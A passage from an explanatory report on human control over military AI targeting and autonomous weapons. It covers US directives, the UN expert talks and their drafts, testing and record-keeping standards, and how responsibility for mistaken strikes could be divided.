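One missing condition can make the others useless. The analysts in the Uruzgan case were right about the children but could not stop the attack. In Kabul, the people watching had eight hours but little information about the driver. Before the Minab strike, senior officers reportedly had the authority to hold the target back and had been warned that the data were old, but they approved it to save time.

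### American rules

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in 2023 and which was still in effect in May 2026, according to Lyngaas. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open. Some flexibility makes sense, because a gun that shoots down incoming shells has to react faster than a drone crew following a car. But without a minimum for time or evidence, an outsider can hardly ever show that a commander has broken the rule.

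The directive covers weapons, so it is a poor fit for Maven Smart System, which recommends targets but does not fire anything. Pentagon guidelines from 2020 use a similar phrase about appropriate judgement and apply it to officials' use of AI in general, including decision support. They are no more precise than the directive about what that judgement requires.

The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy also covers decision support, though its purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI. It calls for an "AI-first" force and for redesigning military workflows around current AI, Military Times reports. Faster workflows could give reviewers more time for each target if the number of targets stayed the same. But General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, said the system he built there could handle more than 1,000 targets a day, with capacity for more.

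The United States also launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023. It covers military AI generally, including decision support. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve AI systems to understand the systems' limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. They should also test each system for clearly defined uses throughout its life, and let their own defence staff audit how developers built it. The declaration is not legally binding, and it creates no inspectors and no penalty for ignoring these provisions.

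### The UN talks

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. A group of government experts spent three years drafting possible rules. Its December draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Software that recommends a target for a person to approve falls outside this definition.

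Under the draft, states should prevent and mitigate automation bias as far as possible. With a weapon that needs no operator, automation bias can affect only the people who supervise it or decide to launch it. An analyst who approves a machine's recommendations all day is more exposed to this bias, but the draft would not have covered her work.

Even for the weapons it covered, the draft met the five conditions unevenly.

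| Condition | December 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Relevant information | Tests that show what the weapon can and cannot do, and displays that people can understand |
| Time | Limits on how long the weapon operates, but no minimum time for a person's judgement |
| Competence | Training for operators and commanders |
| Authority to refuse | A way to deactivate the weapon or have it deactivate itself, but no protection for someone who refuses to use it |
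| Records | Investigation and reporting of incidents, but no explicit duty to keep logs |

A July 2026 draft went further on records by requiring the weapons to be traceable and explainable as well as predictable and reliable, according to ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The text the experts adopted in September omitted all four requirements. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text, which also lost its references to design and development. The adopted version does affirm that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement.

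States disagree about what that means in practice. Russia told a preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own methods of control, according to a machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the words "control" and "human judgment" set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. The United States had also sought flexibility on human judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

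The review conference in November 2026 extended the work for two years. The experts now have a mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Reuters, *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement. Campaigners said it merely postponed the problem (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

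The ICRC wants stricter rules than the experts agreed on. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. Its working paper describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. An autonomous weapon set to target that bus could strike it after it had stopped being a lawful target, which is much less likely with a tank. These proposals cover only autonomous weapons, so they would not have applied to the choice of the school in Minab, because people approved that target list.

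In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) warn that decision-support software may greatly increase civilian deaths even though a person remains in charge. They propose assessing each capability, such as facial recognition, wherever it appears. A public database would describe the capability, its uses and its known risks. Developers would keep a more detailed and probably secret record for each military system, naming the people responsible at every stage. This approach would cover software on an analyst's screen as well as on a drone, but outsiders could not check the developers' records if they were secret.

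### Matching control to the weapon

The best form of human control for one weapon may be useless for another. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, reject any single rule. They compare air-defence systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, with the Israeli Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars. For Iron Dome, they think it may be enough for a person to watch and be able to intervene, because the rockets carry no people and leave little time for a decision. With the Harpy, the risk to civilians can change while it circles, since the enemy may move a mobile radar next to a school.

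They apply the same reasoning to a Dutch proposal to let commanders satisfy the control requirement at the planning stage. This may work for a known military site, but it works badly for targets that forces find during an operation, because planners have not seen the people or surroundings the weapon will encounter.

Whatever the weapon, Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to catch errors that would harm civilians, remain answerable in criminal law, and make the moral decision to take a life. By default, people would keep a high level of control over selecting and attacking targets, but states could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses.

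One argument for human control is that machines make different mistakes from people. Researchers have tricked image software into labelling a school bus an ostrich and a turtle a rifle. A person would easily catch either error, so human control could be worth having even if the machine were more accurate on average. The argument is weaker for errors that look plausible. A person looking at a thermal image may also mistake a shovel for a rifle, and the machine's label may make that mistake more likely.

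Their framework is for weapons, but the idea that control should vary also suits decision support. A reviewer may need only a moment to approve a recommendation to track an unknown aircraft. If the software recommended attacking a man because it linked him to an armed group, she would need to read the underlying intelligence before approving. A single deadline for both decisions would give her too much time for the first or too little for the second.

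### Testing before use

An overall accuracy figure can hide the conditions in which software fails. In an invented test, a detector processes 900 images of open desert by day and gets 2% wrong, then processes 100 images of towns at night and gets 30% wrong. It makes 48 mistakes in 1,000 images, so its developer could advertise accuracy of just over 95%, but a unit that used it only in towns at night would get a wrong result almost one time in three. Testers therefore need to report results separately for each kind of terrain, weather and object. They should also report missed targets separately from false alarms.

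Testing a detector across different conditions takes a lot of images. If it makes no mistakes in 300 independent tests, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate in those conditions is below 1%. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and five classes of object make 60 combinations, so meeting the same standard in each would take 18,000 images. Three hundred frames from one video would not count as 300 independent tests, because they nearly all show the same thing.

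Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, doubts that anyone could reliably test more complex systems. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that small changes in the input to statistical AI can produce very different outputs. No set of tests can cover every small change. Testing can still reveal common failures and show where there is too little evidence to trust the software.

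Those results should determine where units may use it. The UN experts' draft listed limits for an autonomous weapon on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. A commander could limit decision-support software in a similar way. If nobody has tested a detector in snow, the software could show analysts the picture without a label when there is snow on the ground.

Testers have to repeat their tests after an update, because a new version can do better overall but worse on one kind of object. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies or attacks targets. With software that learns from examples, developers may not know whether a change is significant until they rerun the tests. It is safer to run a standard set of tests after every update and reserve the full legal review for updates that change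 the results.

Testing the software alone also leaves out the person who uses it. Mysyshyn wants tests that put operators under realistic time pressure and check whether they can interrupt the system. Planting errors would show how many of them a normal crew catches at its normal pace. For a platform like Maven, some of the planted errors should be outdated database entries like the one for Minab.

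### Learning after use

However good the tests are, the enemy and the terrain will differ from those in the test set. An armed force can learn from these differences only if it keeps the right records.

| Question after a suspected error | Record needed to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did software propose the target? | Where each recommendation came from, and which version of the software produced it |
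| Did it misread an image or repeat an old entry? | The images and database entries it used, with their dates |
| Could the reviewer have caught the error? | What her screen showed and how long she looked |
| Did anyone object? | Every objection, who received it and what they decided |

The Pentagon has said it cannot answer even the first of these questions for its 2024 airstrikes in Iraq. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an opinion piece by a campaigner, cites this as evidence that governments do not understand the systems they use. But staff may simply not have recorded which leads came from software. In either case, neither the Pentagon nor its critics can use those strikes as evidence about AI's accuracy.

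Chapa warned that it can be hard to reconstruct why a complex system made a recommendation. Staff can still record the recommendation, along with the inputs and the software version. Investigators can then rerun the case to see whether a newer image or a corrected database entry would have changed the result.

Reviewing only the attacks that draw complaints does not produce an error rate. Steven Feldstein, now at the Carnegie Endowment, told the hearing that the Pentagon should collect data from its operations and check whether AI-assisted systems identified the intended targets correctly. Checking a random sample of attacks would make this practical. If, hypothetically, 20 of 1,000 attacks hit the wrong target, a sample of 50 would miss all 20 errors about 36% of the time, and a sample of 150 would miss them all about 4% of the time. Investigators would still need evidence from outside the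 original video, or they might repeat the crew's mistake.

Federal law requires the Pentagon to report to Congress each year on civilian casualties, but not to say whether AI contributed to an incident. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding that information to the report. This would take little work if staff had already recorded AI's role, and would show where they had not.

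In 2022, the Pentagon adopted an action plan for learning from civilian harm. It included a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for analysis and training, which federal law requires the Pentagon to operate. The inspector general's May 2026 review found a loss of staff. It also found that funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm had ended and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting, according to Military Times.

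These losses make oversight harder. Without the platform, staff will find it harder to compare strikes. With fewer specialists, each case will get less time and expertise. And if the steering committee does not meet, an analyst who finds a pattern has no obvious group of senior officials to take it to. The Pentagon would therefore be less likely to know if more civilians died as a result, though the inspector general's findings do not show that this happened.

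### Who is responsible for a wrong approval

Suppose software labels a farmer's shovel a rifle, an analyst agrees, and a commander orders an attack that kills the farmer. The people and institutions involved may each have contributed to the mistake in a different way.

| | Possible fault | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Operator or analyst | Approved the label without looking at the image | She had seconds, or the image was too poor to check |
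| Commander | Used the software where its error rate was high or unknown, or set a pace that ruled out checks | He reasonably relied on his staff and on the test results |
| Developer | Knew of a fault and did not disclose it | The military supplied bad data or used the software outside the tested conditions |
| State | Failed to test the system, verify targets or investigate errors | Its forces took every feasible precaution |

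The Pentagon's position is that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. The UN experts' 2025 draft also ruled out transferring responsibility to machines. These positions do little to settle how responsibility is divided between the analyst and the commander, and they leave out the people who built and tested the software.

Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said an investigation into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved. Investigators would need to see the test results and find out whether the commander had seen them. If the commander knew that the detector was wrong 30% of the time in towns at night and used it there without further checks, he could hardly call the mistake unforeseeable. If the developer had given him only the overall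 figure of 95%, more of the blame would fall on the developer and the officials who accepted that figure.

Criminal responsibility is harder to establish because a conviction for an international crime generally requires intent or knowledge, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini. If an autonomous weapon attacks civilians because of a strange recognition error, the commander, the programmers and the officials who reviewed the weapon may all truthfully say they did not expect it. There may then be no one criminally responsible for an act that would have been a war crime if a person had chosen it. The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks this problem disappears if commanders use such weapons only where they know enough to be sure an attack would be permissible, because a commander who uses them elsewhere is to blame. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that commanders often cannot know that much on a crowded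 and fast-changing battlefield.

When software only makes recommendations, a person always approves the attack. This makes it easier to find someone to blame, but that person may not be the one most at fault. An analyst who had 20 seconds to decide, no access to the intelligence and no power to refuse could do little to prevent a mistaken attack. Punishing her would not change the software, the deadline or the commander's instructions.

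The state can be responsible even when no individual has committed a crime, because it answers for the conduct of its armed forces. It may owe compensation to the farmer's family. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this but argue that payment cannot replace criminal trials, which punish individuals and publicly condemn what they did. Compensation does not rule out a trial, and the state can pay it promptly without waiting for one.

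Conn and colleagues suggest following aviation's example. After a mid-air collision, investigators look at the aircraft's whole history, including its design, certification and maintenance, as well as the pilots' last actions. A similar investigation of the farmer's case would examine how the developers labelled their training images, who approved the software for that area, and who decided that one analyst could check so many targets in a day.
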